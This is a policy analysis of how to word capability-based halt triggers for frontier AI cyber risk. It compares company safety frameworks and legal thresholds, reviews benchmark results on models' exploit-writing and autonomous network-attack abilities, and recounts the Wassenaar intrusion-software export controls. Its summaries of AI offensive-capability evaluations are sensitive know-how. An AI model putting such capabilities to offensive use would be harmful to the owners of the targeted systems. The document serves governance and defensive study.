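If the definition uses the words "capable of", it applies to a model based on its abilities, so the dispute between Anthropic and its doubters over Mythos Preview does not affect the result. A third party can judge whether the definition applies by testing the model, without inspecting the training data or relying on the developer's account of its intentions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber would be classified the same way if they had the same abilities.

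The phrase "specially designed" is mostly what kept ordinary products out of the Wassenaar controls. A test based only on capability would cover an email program, which can deliver intrusion software, and a compiler, which can help generate it. It would also cover a general-purpose model that can reproduce a textbook exploit. The missile definition can omit a design test because it sets figures for load and range. A cyber trigger based on capability needs something comparable, or it will cover every competent programming model.

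A drafter also has to say which version of a model the definition applies to. Anthropic released its 2026 model Mythos 5 in two configurations. One of them, Fable 5, uses classifiers, which are separate programs that detect cyber requests and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In cyber tests, Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 without these safeguards scores far higher. If the trigger applied to the product, Mythos 5 might set it off and Fable 5 might not, even though both use the same underlying model.

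A definition used to halt training has to apply to the underlying model. During training there is no product yet, and anyone who stole the model would not bother to take the classifiers. Refusals should be set aside for the same reasons. Someone who judged GPT-5.6 Sol by the 1.5% of attack requests it completed would have concluded that it could do almost nothing, so the tester should measure a version that attempts the tasks. The tester should also measure the version that exists at the time, since a model in training is a series of snapshots, and Anthropic says that it generally evaluates several of them before release.

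### Can a developer leave the cyber skill out?

A capability trigger would be easy to comply with if cyber ability were a separate part of a model, because a developer could leave that part out or remove it and continue with the rest. Anthropic has tried both leaving cyber ability out of a model and removing it.

Anthropic attempted removal with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released about a week after Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* says that during training the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower cyber skill while keeping everything else. The new model beat Opus 4.6 on a range of benchmarks, with notable gains on the hardest software engineering tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, described its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. General ability therefore rose while cyber ability stayed roughly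 the same, which counts as a partial success. It's hard to say how much the intervention contributed, because Anthropic had no normally trained twin model for comparison. The announcement also gives no details of the method.

Anthropic avoided training its next models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks. Opus 5, released in July 2026, is the more informative case because it was such a strong programmer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, it more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, a software engineering benchmark, and beat every other model. On another coding test, it came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score. Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 shows what happens to cyber skill when general ability improves without training for attack. Comparing it with Mythos 5 shows how far cyber skill can differ between two models that are about equally good at coding.

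The cyber results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, with the safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits of the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: share of open source targets where the model at least caused a memory-safety crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
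| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it took over the program's control flow | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The number of full Firefox exploits rose sixfold from one model to the next without any deliberate cyber training. Anthropic attributes this to the model becoming more generally capable, and a jump that size is hard to explain otherwise. Anthropic gives the same explanation for whatever cyber skill Claude Sonnet 5 has, though it is much weaker at such tasks than Mythos 5.

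Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills to some degree. Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but turns fewer of them into working exploits, and it took control of 4 OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. This fits the suspicion that the Mythos models had some extra training relevant to attacks, but Mythos 5 could also be a stronger model in ways that coding benchmarks don't measure.

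The gap mostly disappears in simulated attacks on company networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested an early snapshot of Opus 5 on networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which real attackers commonly exploit. The institute judged that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed one network attack in 8 of 10 attempts. In a better defended network that no model had completed, it got one step further than any model before it, although it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. The networks had no active defenders, and the institute gave the model its starting point inside them. Even so, avoiding cyber training seems to have held back the most technical cyber skills and made little difference to ordinary network attacks.

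The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a par with Mythos Preview, and that the institute sees attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming.

Longer-run measurements are less decisive. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of building exploits, into a single index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. But the index tracks cyber scores against time rather than coding scores, so a model can be ahead of the trend either because its developer trained it on attacks or because it is ahead in everything.

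The evidence favours Anthropic's claim that cyber skill comes largely with general skill, though all the detailed figures come from one company with an interest in the answer. The results for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 suggest that a developer can hold back exploit-writing skill for a while. Opus 5 came out roughly three months after Opus 4.7 and wrote working exploits in more than half of its attempts on the Firefox test, even though Anthropic had kept it away from cyber tasks.

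### The effect on general-purpose models

A halt trigger worded as "capable of" will therefore mostly catch general-purpose models, which meet it by becoming good at programming. A developer can't comply by training only on harmless material. If coding and reasoning keep improving, every leading developer will eventually meet the condition, including those that never wanted a cyber model. Such a model has no separate cyber component to switch off, so the halt also stops progress on whatever else it was learning, such as chemistry or law. People who propose such a trigger should say openly that it limits general capability, as measured by cyber skill.

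That isn't a reason to go back to "specially designed". Under that wording, a developer could train the same general model, with the same ability to break into computer systems, and avoid the trigger by never making a cyber edition. GPT-5.6-Cyber suggests that such an edition adds rather little to what the general model can do.

"Capable of" also gives developers a better incentive. "Specially designed" would exempt a developer that avoids training on attacks, however dangerous its model turns out to be, whereas under "capable of" that restraint would delay the trigger only for as long as it kept the model from becoming capable. The figures for Opus 5 suggest that the delay could be useful, perhaps a model generation, if the trigger depended on writing difficult exploits, but it would be close to nothing if the trigger depended on breaking into a small, poorly defended company network.

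## Setting the level of capability

A trigger worded as "capable of" has to state a level of capability, and the 2013 definition of intrusion software doesn't give one. A drafter can narrow a definition by requiring several features at once, as the Wassenaar states did in the other control they adopted in December 2013, or by requiring something difficult, as AI companies have mostly tried to do.

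### The network surveillance entry

Entry 5.A.1.j covers equipment that monitors the traffic of whole networks. BIS describes the intended products as systems that governments buy to tap a national or regional internet backbone, search the traffic for information about particular people, and work out who is in contact with whom. A system falls under the entry only if it does all of the following:

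- reads traffic at the level of applications, so that it sees an email or a call and not just packets
- extracts content, and data about that content, from the traffic
- indexes what it has extracted
- searches by "hard selectors", which are details tied to a person, such as a name, an email address or a phone number
- maps the relationships of a person or a group

The system must also read, extract and index data on a "carrier class" network. BIS takes this to mean a backbone that handles the data of an entire city or country. BIS gives no technical figures because backbones vary so much in size. The entry does not cover a system that can handle only a campus or a few people at a time.

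A company's firewall has some of these features, since it reads traffic at the level of applications and may keep a searchable log. BIS says the entry doesn't cover it because a firewall is not surveillance equipment, most network security products don't search by hard selectors, and the network is too small. Any one of these reasons is enough to exclude it, without a dispute over the meaning of a word like "defeat".

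Each of the five features is common by itself. Search engines index text, phone companies look up records by name, and marketing firms map relationships. Very few products combine all five across a country, and those that do are mostly for mass surveillance. The entry drew much less protest than the intrusion controls did.

However, a supplier can avoid the control by leaving out a required feature. Under the American version, a component counts only if it has every feature itself, so a company could sell the relationship mapping as separate equipment. A companion entry narrows this gap by covering software specially designed to provide the features of a controlled system.

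Cumulative conditions suit products because a designer chooses each feature separately. A firewall maker has no reason to add a search by phone number. But a model's abilities tend to rise together as it gets better at programming. If a trigger requires a model to find flaws, exploit them and then move through a network, the model will usually meet it once it acquires the hardest of those skills. The other conditions still matter somewhat, because the skills don't rise in perfect step. Opus 5, for example, lagged Mythos 5 in exploiting flaws but not in finding them. For the most part, though, requiring every skill on a list sets the trigger at the level of the hardest one, and requiring any one of them sets it at the level of the easiest.

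### OpenAI's High and Critical

The existing wording closest to a halt trigger is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the level called "Critical", the policy is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

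- With tools but without human intervention, it can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels", in many critical systems that are both hardened and in real use.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise novel strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

The exploit route includes nearly everything the 2013 definition lacks. It requires unpatched flaws, many well-defended targets and no human help. The attack route does not require zero-days, critical systems or "many" targets, but it does require novelty. Because "or" joins the two routes, a model could reach Critical by inventing one new kind of attack and using it against a few hardened targets, even if it used only known flaws.

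A model reaches "High", the level below Critical, if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws. In December 2025 OpenAI described High models more plainly, as able to develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. One zero-day exploit against a well-defended system is therefore enough for High. Critical requires many such exploits, across a range of severities, developed without human involvement.

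OpenAI derived both levels from "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but neither level's definition includes harm. A tester can therefore decide whether a model is Critical without predicting whether it would cause such harm. Separating the reason for a threshold from the test for it is sensible, and the Wassenaar states did the same when they left their worries about spyware out of the definition of intrusion software.

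### Other companies and two legal texts

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind, defines its cyber threshold by harm. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it provides enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't include zero-days, hardened targets or autonomy. In April 2026 Google introduced a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some risks, but not for cyber.

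Meta also starts from outcomes. The test in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario the company considered potentially catastrophic. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced in April 2026, uses the test of whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. Under the new wording, a model can meet the test even if rival models would also have made the attack possible, which the old wording ruled out.

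Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, has no cyber threshold. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The omission is odd, since Anthropic's Mythos models did much to make cyber capability a public issue. The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic may think that cyberattacks fall short of that.

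The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must assess in the most capable models. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the code and with California's law. The framework describes the risk as enabling large-scale sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. The code lets each developer set its own levels, and OpenAI's top tier repeats the Critical wording almost exactly.

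California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, is more specific about harm. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This includes harm from a cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. The law uses the definition to determine what developers must plan for and disclose, but not to trigger a halt.

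| Wording | Function | Target | Autonomy | Scale | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to cyber operations | "Reasonably hardened", in one of its examples | Automation, in its examples | Implied by "scaling" | Not in the wording |
| OpenAI, Critical, by exploits | Finds zero-days and builds working exploits | Hardened, real-world, critical systems | No human intervention | Many systems, all severity levels | Not in the wording |
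| OpenAI, Critical, by attacks | Devises and carries out novel attacks | Hardened | Only a high-level goal | None | Not in the wording |
| Google | Helps with high-impact attacks | None | None | "Severe scale", applied to the harm | Additional expected harm |
| Meta | Contributes substantially to a threat scenario | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the scenario | A catastrophic outcome |
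| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | | | | |
| EU code | Enables sophisticated attacks | Includes critical systems | None | Large-scale | Left to the developer's risk tiers |
| SB 53 | Carries out a cyberattack | None | No meaningful human oversight | A single incident | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |

OpenAI's Critical wording is the only one in the table that describes the target in much detail. The wordings that quantify or forecast the harm specify almost nothing about what the model must do.

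### Where the companies agree

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include all four companies. Its February 2026 report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, finds agreement on two thresholds. The first is uplift, the industry's term for help that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The second is a model that carries out a whole attack without human intervention. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker.

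The members have not agreed on what the key adjectives in their thresholds mean. The thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgment about how much uplift qualifies. Some refer to targets with "hardened" or "state of the art" security, but there is limited consensus on what good security practice looks like. Most frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally say little about expert, well-funded groups, although the Forum notes that those groups may be able to do the most harm.

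For a halt trigger, uplift is the weaker of the two ideas. It measures how much a model helps a person, so the result depends on which person the drafter has in mind. It also needs a baseline, and the companies have picked different ones. Google compares its model with a world without generative AI. When OpenAI decides which risks to track, it asks whether tools available around 2021 could already do the same harm. Amazon's threshold, which the Forum reproduces, counts only the help a model gives beyond other publicly available research and tools.

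Amazon's baseline moves, so once a competitor publishes a model with the same skill, Amazon's model no longer adds anything and falls below the threshold without having changed. The General Software Note, which exempts widely available software from export controls, works in a similar way. That makes sense for export controls, since refusing a licence for something anybody can download achieves nothing. In a halt trigger, it would mean that the first developer to reach a dangerous level must stop while everybody after it may continue.

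A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Compared with the tools available in 2021, almost any current coding model gives a beginner significant help with almost any programming task, including breaking into computer systems.

### A red line turned into a test

Scientists have tried to set the limit at autonomous attacks. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety declared that no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. A statement like this is good for getting signatures, but an engineer can't test a model against it because it doesn't specify a target or a task.

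In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues from Fudan University, Concordia AI and other institutions separate out one part of the red line, which they call autonomous penetration. A model has this ability if it can break into a remote server and obtain a shell, meaning a prompt from which it can run any command, without human help or instructions specific to the target.

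The test used 30 known vulnerabilities in free and open source software, each of which allows an attacker to run code remotely. There were ten servers for each vulnerability, 300 in total. Half of the servers ran the vulnerable program beside one program with no known flaws, and the other half ran it beside three. The model received only the server's network address and ordinary tools, including the port scanner Nmap and the penetration testing toolkit Metasploit. It had to find out what was running, work out which program was vulnerable and exploit it. Data execution prevention and address space layout randomisation were switched on.

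All 19 models that Luo and colleagues tested succeeded on some attempts, from 10.7% for the weakest to 69.3% for the strongest. Success rose with general ability. When the strongest models failed, it was usually because of weak tools or bad use of them, not poor reasoning.

This operational test is well drafted. Its outcome is binary, its starting access is explicit, and anyone can repeat it because the team published it. It also comes close to describing a break-in in terms of access rules. But the test is far easier than the red line it came from. The flaws were already public, Metasploit includes ready-made exploits for many such flaws, and the servers had no active defenders. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a damaging attack would also require moving through the network and gaining further privileges.

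A trigger that read "the model can autonomously penetrate a server" would have halted all 19 models if a single success were enough. Function and autonomy together therefore still don't set a useful level of capability. The red line relied on harm to set that level, but the test leaves harm out.

### Defining by effect

Some people would rather keep harm in the definition. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy has used computing power as a stand-in for danger because chips are easy to count. Their example is the export framework of January 2025, which relied on computing thresholds. Within four months, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. Gupta and Reddie say officials could renegotiate the rule as a matter of industrial policy because nobody had specified what it was supposed to prevent.

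One proposal defines "AI weaponization" as the intentional use, or the "objective immediate capability", of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, create a decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict, or materially facilitate such effects. The word "immediate" excludes systems that would need substantial retraining, such as a crop-monitoring model that someone could rebuild to spot tanks.

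Much of Gupta and Reddie's "effects-based" definition rests on capability rather than effects. They include capability because intent is hard to prove and comes too late to prevent anything. A system that can generate zero-day exploits counts as weaponised because of what it can do, whatever its developer wants and whether or not anybody has come to harm. When they need the definition to work in advance, then, they rely on function, and they define that function broadly. One of their examples of materially facilitating harm is a model that autonomously discovers software vulnerabilities, which describes every good bug-finding tool.

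A threshold worded in terms of effects requires someone to wait for the harm or forecast it. A halt trigger has to work during training, before the model is released, so it needs a forecast. (A model in training might still do damage by escaping its test environment, but a trigger that worked only after that would be a poor one.) Google's threshold shows what forecasting involves. Suppose a model would let criminals attempt 1,000 extra break-ins a year. If one in a hundred succeeds and costs the victim $10 million, the additional expected harm is $100 million. If one in ten succeeds and costs $50 million, it is $5 billion. Both sets of guesses are defensible for the same model, because the figures depend on how fast companies patch and how many criminals get access.

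Running a test settles a dispute over whether a model can break into a patched server, while a dispute over next year's losses can last until next year.

A threshold based on effects has the advantage of covering harm by routes the drafter didn't think of. Until its 2026 rewrite, Meta's policy had a threshold for widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. A model could defraud a million people of their savings without writing an exploit, and a trigger based on breaking into computers would miss it. A separate trigger for fraud is probably the better answer. The policy can then use harm as OpenAI's does, to explain why the level is set where it is.

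### What each word spares

A level is worth adding only if it lets harmless or mostly useful systems continue. Two systems make a fair test of this. The first is a bug-fixing assistant that reads a company's own code overnight, reports the flaws it finds, writes patches, and attaches an input that crashes the program to show engineers that the flaw is real. The second is a frontier coding model such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

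The word "autonomously" excludes neither the assistant nor coding models. The assistant works overnight without supervision, and developers of coding models compete on how long their models can work alone. The word is still worth including because a model that needs an expert at every step is less dangerous than one that doesn't, but ordinary progress in programming will produce models that meet that requirement.

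The term "zero-day" narrows a trigger less than it seems to. Every new flaw the assistant reports is a zero-day until the report arrives, so a trigger for finding zero-days would halt a purely defensive tool. A trigger that requires a functional exploit, as OpenAI's does, would not halt the assistant, which goes no further than producing a crash. It could still halt the coding model, since Opus 5 went beyond crashes and took control of a few of its OSS-Fuzz targets.

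"Hardened" is the most useful addition to the trigger. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Opus 5 usually got through a poorly maintained company network but never completed the better defended one. A trigger that applied to any network would have halted it, but on that evidence a trigger limited to hardened networks would not have. Neither would halt the bug-fixing assistant, which never attacks a deployed system.

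No one has settled what "hardened" means. OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" for Critical, and a reader can't tell from the wording where one ends and the other begins. Meta's old threshold was clearer because it gave the example of a corporate network that was fully patched and protected by multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The standard will also rise as defenders use AI to fix their own systems. This is reasonable, since the danger depends on the defences, but the trigger needs to specify the date of the defences it refers to. Otherwise a developer and a regulator could disagree about the same model and both be right, one using the defences of 2026 and the other those of 2028.

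If the halt trigger requires a "novel" attack, a developer that wants to keep training could nearly always make a reasonable argument that a given attack was not new, because most attacks recombine known techniques.

OpenAI's Critical threshold uses "many" and "all severity levels" in place of numbers. Read literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that found only the most severe flaws, which OpenAI can hardly have intended. "Many" has no upper or lower limit. Mythos Preview, which produced zero-day exploits for every major operating system and browser, would be at or close to Critical on a plain reading. Yet the UK institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a par with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI rated none of its models before the summer of 2026 higher than High. Either OpenAI requires much more than the wording suggests, or the results that put the two models level don't measure what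 Critical is about, and an outsider can't tell which.

Even the strictest of these wordings would exempt frontier coding models only briefly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, its next general model. Internal tests had shown significant advances in both cybersecurity and agentic coding, meaning programming that a model does largely by itself. Later that month OpenAI committed to revising the framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The level therefore determines when a halt trigger reaches general-purpose models, and perhaps how many generations of them are built before then, but not whether it reaches them.

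The choice of number therefore matters more than the choice of adjective, and a threshold can include numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has two: a model meets it by replacing the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or by helping to double the pace of progress. A similar cyber threshold, built on the access-rule description of a break-in, might read: *given only a target's name and no further human help, the model gains control, from outside, of at least N of the M fully patched, widely used systems tested, through flaws their makers do not know about.* The bug-fixing assistant would fall below this threshold. Mythos Preview would probably have met it in April 2026 for most values of N. Whether Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol meet it depends on N, and the debate should be about that number.

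## Exempting defensive work

A trigger that requires a working exploit exempts the bug-fixing assistant, but it does not help defenders who need exploits, such as a tester a bank hires to break into its systems. The 2013 controls originally covered many of these defenders' tools. The states exempted some defensive work in 2017, after the United States had tried to apply the original text and given up.

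### The American proposal of 2015

On May 20, 2015, BIS published its proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in the Federal Register. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the controlled tools and know-how to any country except Canada. BIS wrote that the tools included penetration testing products and the know-how included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

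Parts of the proposal were stricter than what the Wassenaar states had agreed. BIS wanted to remove these items from the American exemption for mass-market software, and to refuse licences by default for anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". It promised a more favourable review for American subsidiaries, for commercial partners in certain allied countries, and for the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Applicants would have had to hand over source code if BIS asked.

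American law also counts sharing controlled information with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). Under the proposal, a professor might have needed a licence to explain an exploit to a foreign graduate student.

BIS asked the public whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research. Almost 300 comments arrived, and many of their writers thought it would.

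### What the commenters feared

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that the security companies Symantec and FireEye and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected. Many of the complaints were about the breadth of the definition, which Bratus had already criticised, and others were about particular kinds of work that would slow down or stop.

In his own comment to the government, Bratus (2015) described a project on the security of "smart grid" devices, which electricity companies use to manage their networks. He could examine the devices only under a non-disclosure agreement that prevented him from publishing the details, so the exemption for published research would not have covered the work. He also pointed to hacking contests and training courses, where students attack deliberately vulnerable software, and to a tool that the networking company Cisco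 had released for victims of the TeslaCrypt ransomware. Cisco's tool was itself an exploit, because it used a flaw in the ransomware to recover the victims' files.

Dave Aitel ran Immunity, which sells penetration testing tools and training. He told The Christian Science Monitor (*Industry warns proposed arms export rule will thwart basic cyberdefenses*) that about 30% of Immunity's business was foreign, and that he could not sell a product without knowing whether the government would let him ship it. Katie Moussouris worked for HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes. She expected a researcher who waited three months for a licence to lose the bounty to someone else.

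Four members of Congress raised a more awkward problem in a letter that SecurityWeek quoted. Researchers often report flaws to anonymous email addresses that companies set up for the purpose. They can't know who will read the report or what nationality the reader has, so a rule that depends on the recipient is hard to follow.

BIS had tried to reassure researchers that they could still freely send exploits abroad, along with information about how to find flaws. Bratus answered that researchers learn little from a sample of malicious code alone and need an explanation of how it works. He also noted that software companies give low priority to flaws that existing protections already block. The research they value most shows that an attacker can reliably get past those protections, and BIS proposed to control that kind of information. This was the best objection because it didn't depend on an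 unlikely reading of the rule.

### HP and the contest in Japan

Commerce dropped the proposal after the comment period closed in July 2015. Other countries had already adopted the controls, and a case in Japan seemed to confirm the commenters' fears.

Hewlett-Packard (HP) ran the Zero Day Initiative, which bought the flaws researchers demonstrated at the Pwn2Own hacking contests and immediately passed the details to the manufacturers. In 2015 HP withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, planned for that November in Japan. HP manager Jewel Timpe told Threatpost that the company had difficulty "handling, defining and getting the licensing in real time that the contest demands". The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said HP had spent about a million dollars on legal advice, but Timpe would not confirm the figure.

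HP withdrew because it saw no quick way to find out which transfers needed a licence and then get one. There were no reports that a licensing office had refused it anything. The company planned to return to the contest in Canada the next spring because it found the Canadian rules much clearer, although they implemented the same Wassenaar text.

HP may also have read the controls too broadly. According to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* (2015), the Zero Day Initiative warned entrants to the Canadian contest earlier that year that exploits were "export controlled items". The Wassenaar list does not cover finished exploits. But a contestant's explanation of how an exploit worked could have counted as controlled technology, and in 2015 no exemption covered giving it to the manufacturer.

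The damage did not last. Trend Micro (2017), which by then ran the Zero Day Initiative, scheduled the contest for Tokyo on November 1 and 2, 2017, a month before the Wassenaar states agreed on their exemptions. The original text made the contest expensive and risky for a large company, but evidently not impossible.

### Europe's experience

The EU had put the intrusion entries on its control list by 2015. Moussouris wrote in December 2017 that every member of the Arrangement except the United States had implemented them. European security companies therefore worked under the unamended text for about three years, and their experience ought to be a good test of the American predictions.

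Korzak argues that judging the controls would require systematic data on licence applications, approvals and denials, which states have yet to gather and make accessible. The lack of a European outcry could mean that the controls did little harm, that officials ignored routine disclosures, or that researchers never realised they might need a licence. Erka Koivunen of the Finnish security company F-Secure told SecurityWeek that researchers might stop collaborating for fear of breaking such rules, but that it was unclear whether the fear had any basis.

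The European experience suggests that some of the American alarm came from BIS's additions, such as a blanket presumption against zero-day capabilities, which the EU did not have. The 2015 comments are therefore better evidence about flaws in BIS's draft than about how a definition by function affects research in general.

### The renegotiation

In March 2016 the US Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls from the Wassenaar list. Removal required the consent of all 41 members. More than half of them belonged to the EU, which had already adopted the controls and was considering stronger ones. At the December 2016 plenary the members agreed to small changes in wording but rejected the main American requests.

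The American delegation, which included Moussouris and another technical expert from the industry, tried again the following year. In December 2017 the members adopted exemptions for defenders. In *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, an article in The Hill, Moussouris gave the example of WannaCry, a worm that had spread around the world that May. She wrote that licensing paperwork under the old text could have delayed the response to such an attack by days or weeks.

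The two rounds of negotiation produced these changes:

| Entry | 2013 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 and 4.D.4, tools | For the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For the "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software |
| 4.D.4, software tools | No exclusion for updates | Excludes software designed for, and limited to, providing authorised updates and upgrades |
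| 4.E.1, technology | No exclusion for defenders | Excludes vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, but authorities may still check that exporters comply |

American rules date all of these changes to December 2017, but the states seem to have agreed on the phrase "command and control" a year earlier. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for the 2016 plenary records new wording for both tool entries, and King's slides from July 2017 already use the phrase.

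The words "operation" and "communication with" had caused trouble for malware sandboxes, because they exchange data with the malicious programs they run. The new phrase, "command and control", describes the console from which the agency's operator directs the spyware on the journalist's laptop. It is much less likely to cover sandboxes, because they don't direct attacks. This was the only real improvement to the description of the function in the two rounds.

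The note on updates concerns programs that install code on other people's computers, as Chrome's automatic updater does. The computer's owner or operator must authorise the update. Moussouris adds that the updater must not update intrusion software or turn a harmless program into a malicious one. An attacker's delivery tool can work in much the same way as an updater, so authorisation is the main way to tell them apart.

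Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Because these definitions cover activities rather than kinds of information, the same explanation of an exploit is exempt or controlled depending on who receives it and why.

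Both exclusions apply only to technology, so a defender who wanted to send a colleague abroad a copy of an attacker's control software, rather than an explanation of it, still needed a national exemption. The states also left the definition of intrusion software unchanged, and Hinck thought it was still unclear how the amendments helped makers of security products who do neither disclosure nor incident response.

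### The American licence exception

The United States adopted the controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), an interim rule published that October. The rule created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send controlled cyber items to most places without applying for a licence. BIS received 12 comments this time, revised the rule in response, and published the final version in the Federal Register (2022) in May.

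ACE relies on the country groups in American export rules. Group E contains embargoed countries. Group D contains countries that raise particular concerns, and its subgroups include D:1, for national security, and D:5, for arms embargoes. China and Russia are in both of these subgroups.

| Recipient of a controlled tool | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country | Yes |
| A government user from any Group D country | Yes, even to fix a flaw, with narrow exceptions for police and national response teams in places such as Israel and Taiwan |
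| A private user in a D:1 or D:5 country | Not for disclosure or incident response, or for a bank, insurer, civil medical institution or American subsidiary; otherwise generally yes |
| A user elsewhere | No |
| Anyone the exporter has reason to know will use the tool without the system owner's authorisation | Yes, in every country |

The test for government users also covers anyone acting on a government's behalf, and utilities and transport companies in which a government controls at least 25% of the votes. One company complained that having to check a researcher's government connections before talking to him would discourage exporters from working with foreign bug hunters. BIS agreed that some exporters would have to check, but it kept the requirement because governments could otherwise obtain the tools through intermediaries.

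The rule removed much of the worry about foreign students. The ACE restriction on private users from D:1 and D:5 countries does not apply to deemed exports, so a professor may generally share controlled items with a Chinese student in her laboratory, unless the student is acting for a government or the professor has reason to expect misuse.

The owner-authorisation test also applies to exports to allies. In 2022 BIS copied it into the licence exception for encryption products so that exporters could not avoid it by adding encryption to an attack tool.

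BIS estimated that the controls would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year, each taking about half an hour, for a total paperwork cost of $2,520. A commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody supplied another figure. The estimate covers the time spent filling in forms, but not the cost of finding out whether a form is necessary, which was a large part of HP's problem.

### Two cases from the guidance

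In its guidance, BIS considers a researcher who privately reports an exploit to a foreign software company, on the understanding that neither side will publish it. Suppose the researcher has found the font-name flaw in the journalist's document viewer, and the viewer's maker is in China. She emails the company a description of the flaw, a working exploit and several pages on how she got past the viewer's protections. She needs no licence. The controls could cover only the explanation of how she got past the protections, and the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure applies to it because she is sending it to the company so that it can fix the viewer.

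If she sends the same email to a private collector of exploits in China, the exclusion doesn't apply, because the collector isn't responsible for fixing anything. ACE doesn't help her either, so she would probably need a licence for the explanation unless she were about to publish it as research. Examining the email's technical content wouldn't show which of the two rules applies.

In the other case, an American company's head of incident response agrees to train the security staff of a corporate partner in a D:1 country and to give them some of the controlled software. ACE covers this. The partner then mentions that it has invited a few government officials, who may bring technical consultants. BIS says the trainer now needs a licence, even though the course and the software haven't changed, because the officials and the consultants advising their government are all government users.

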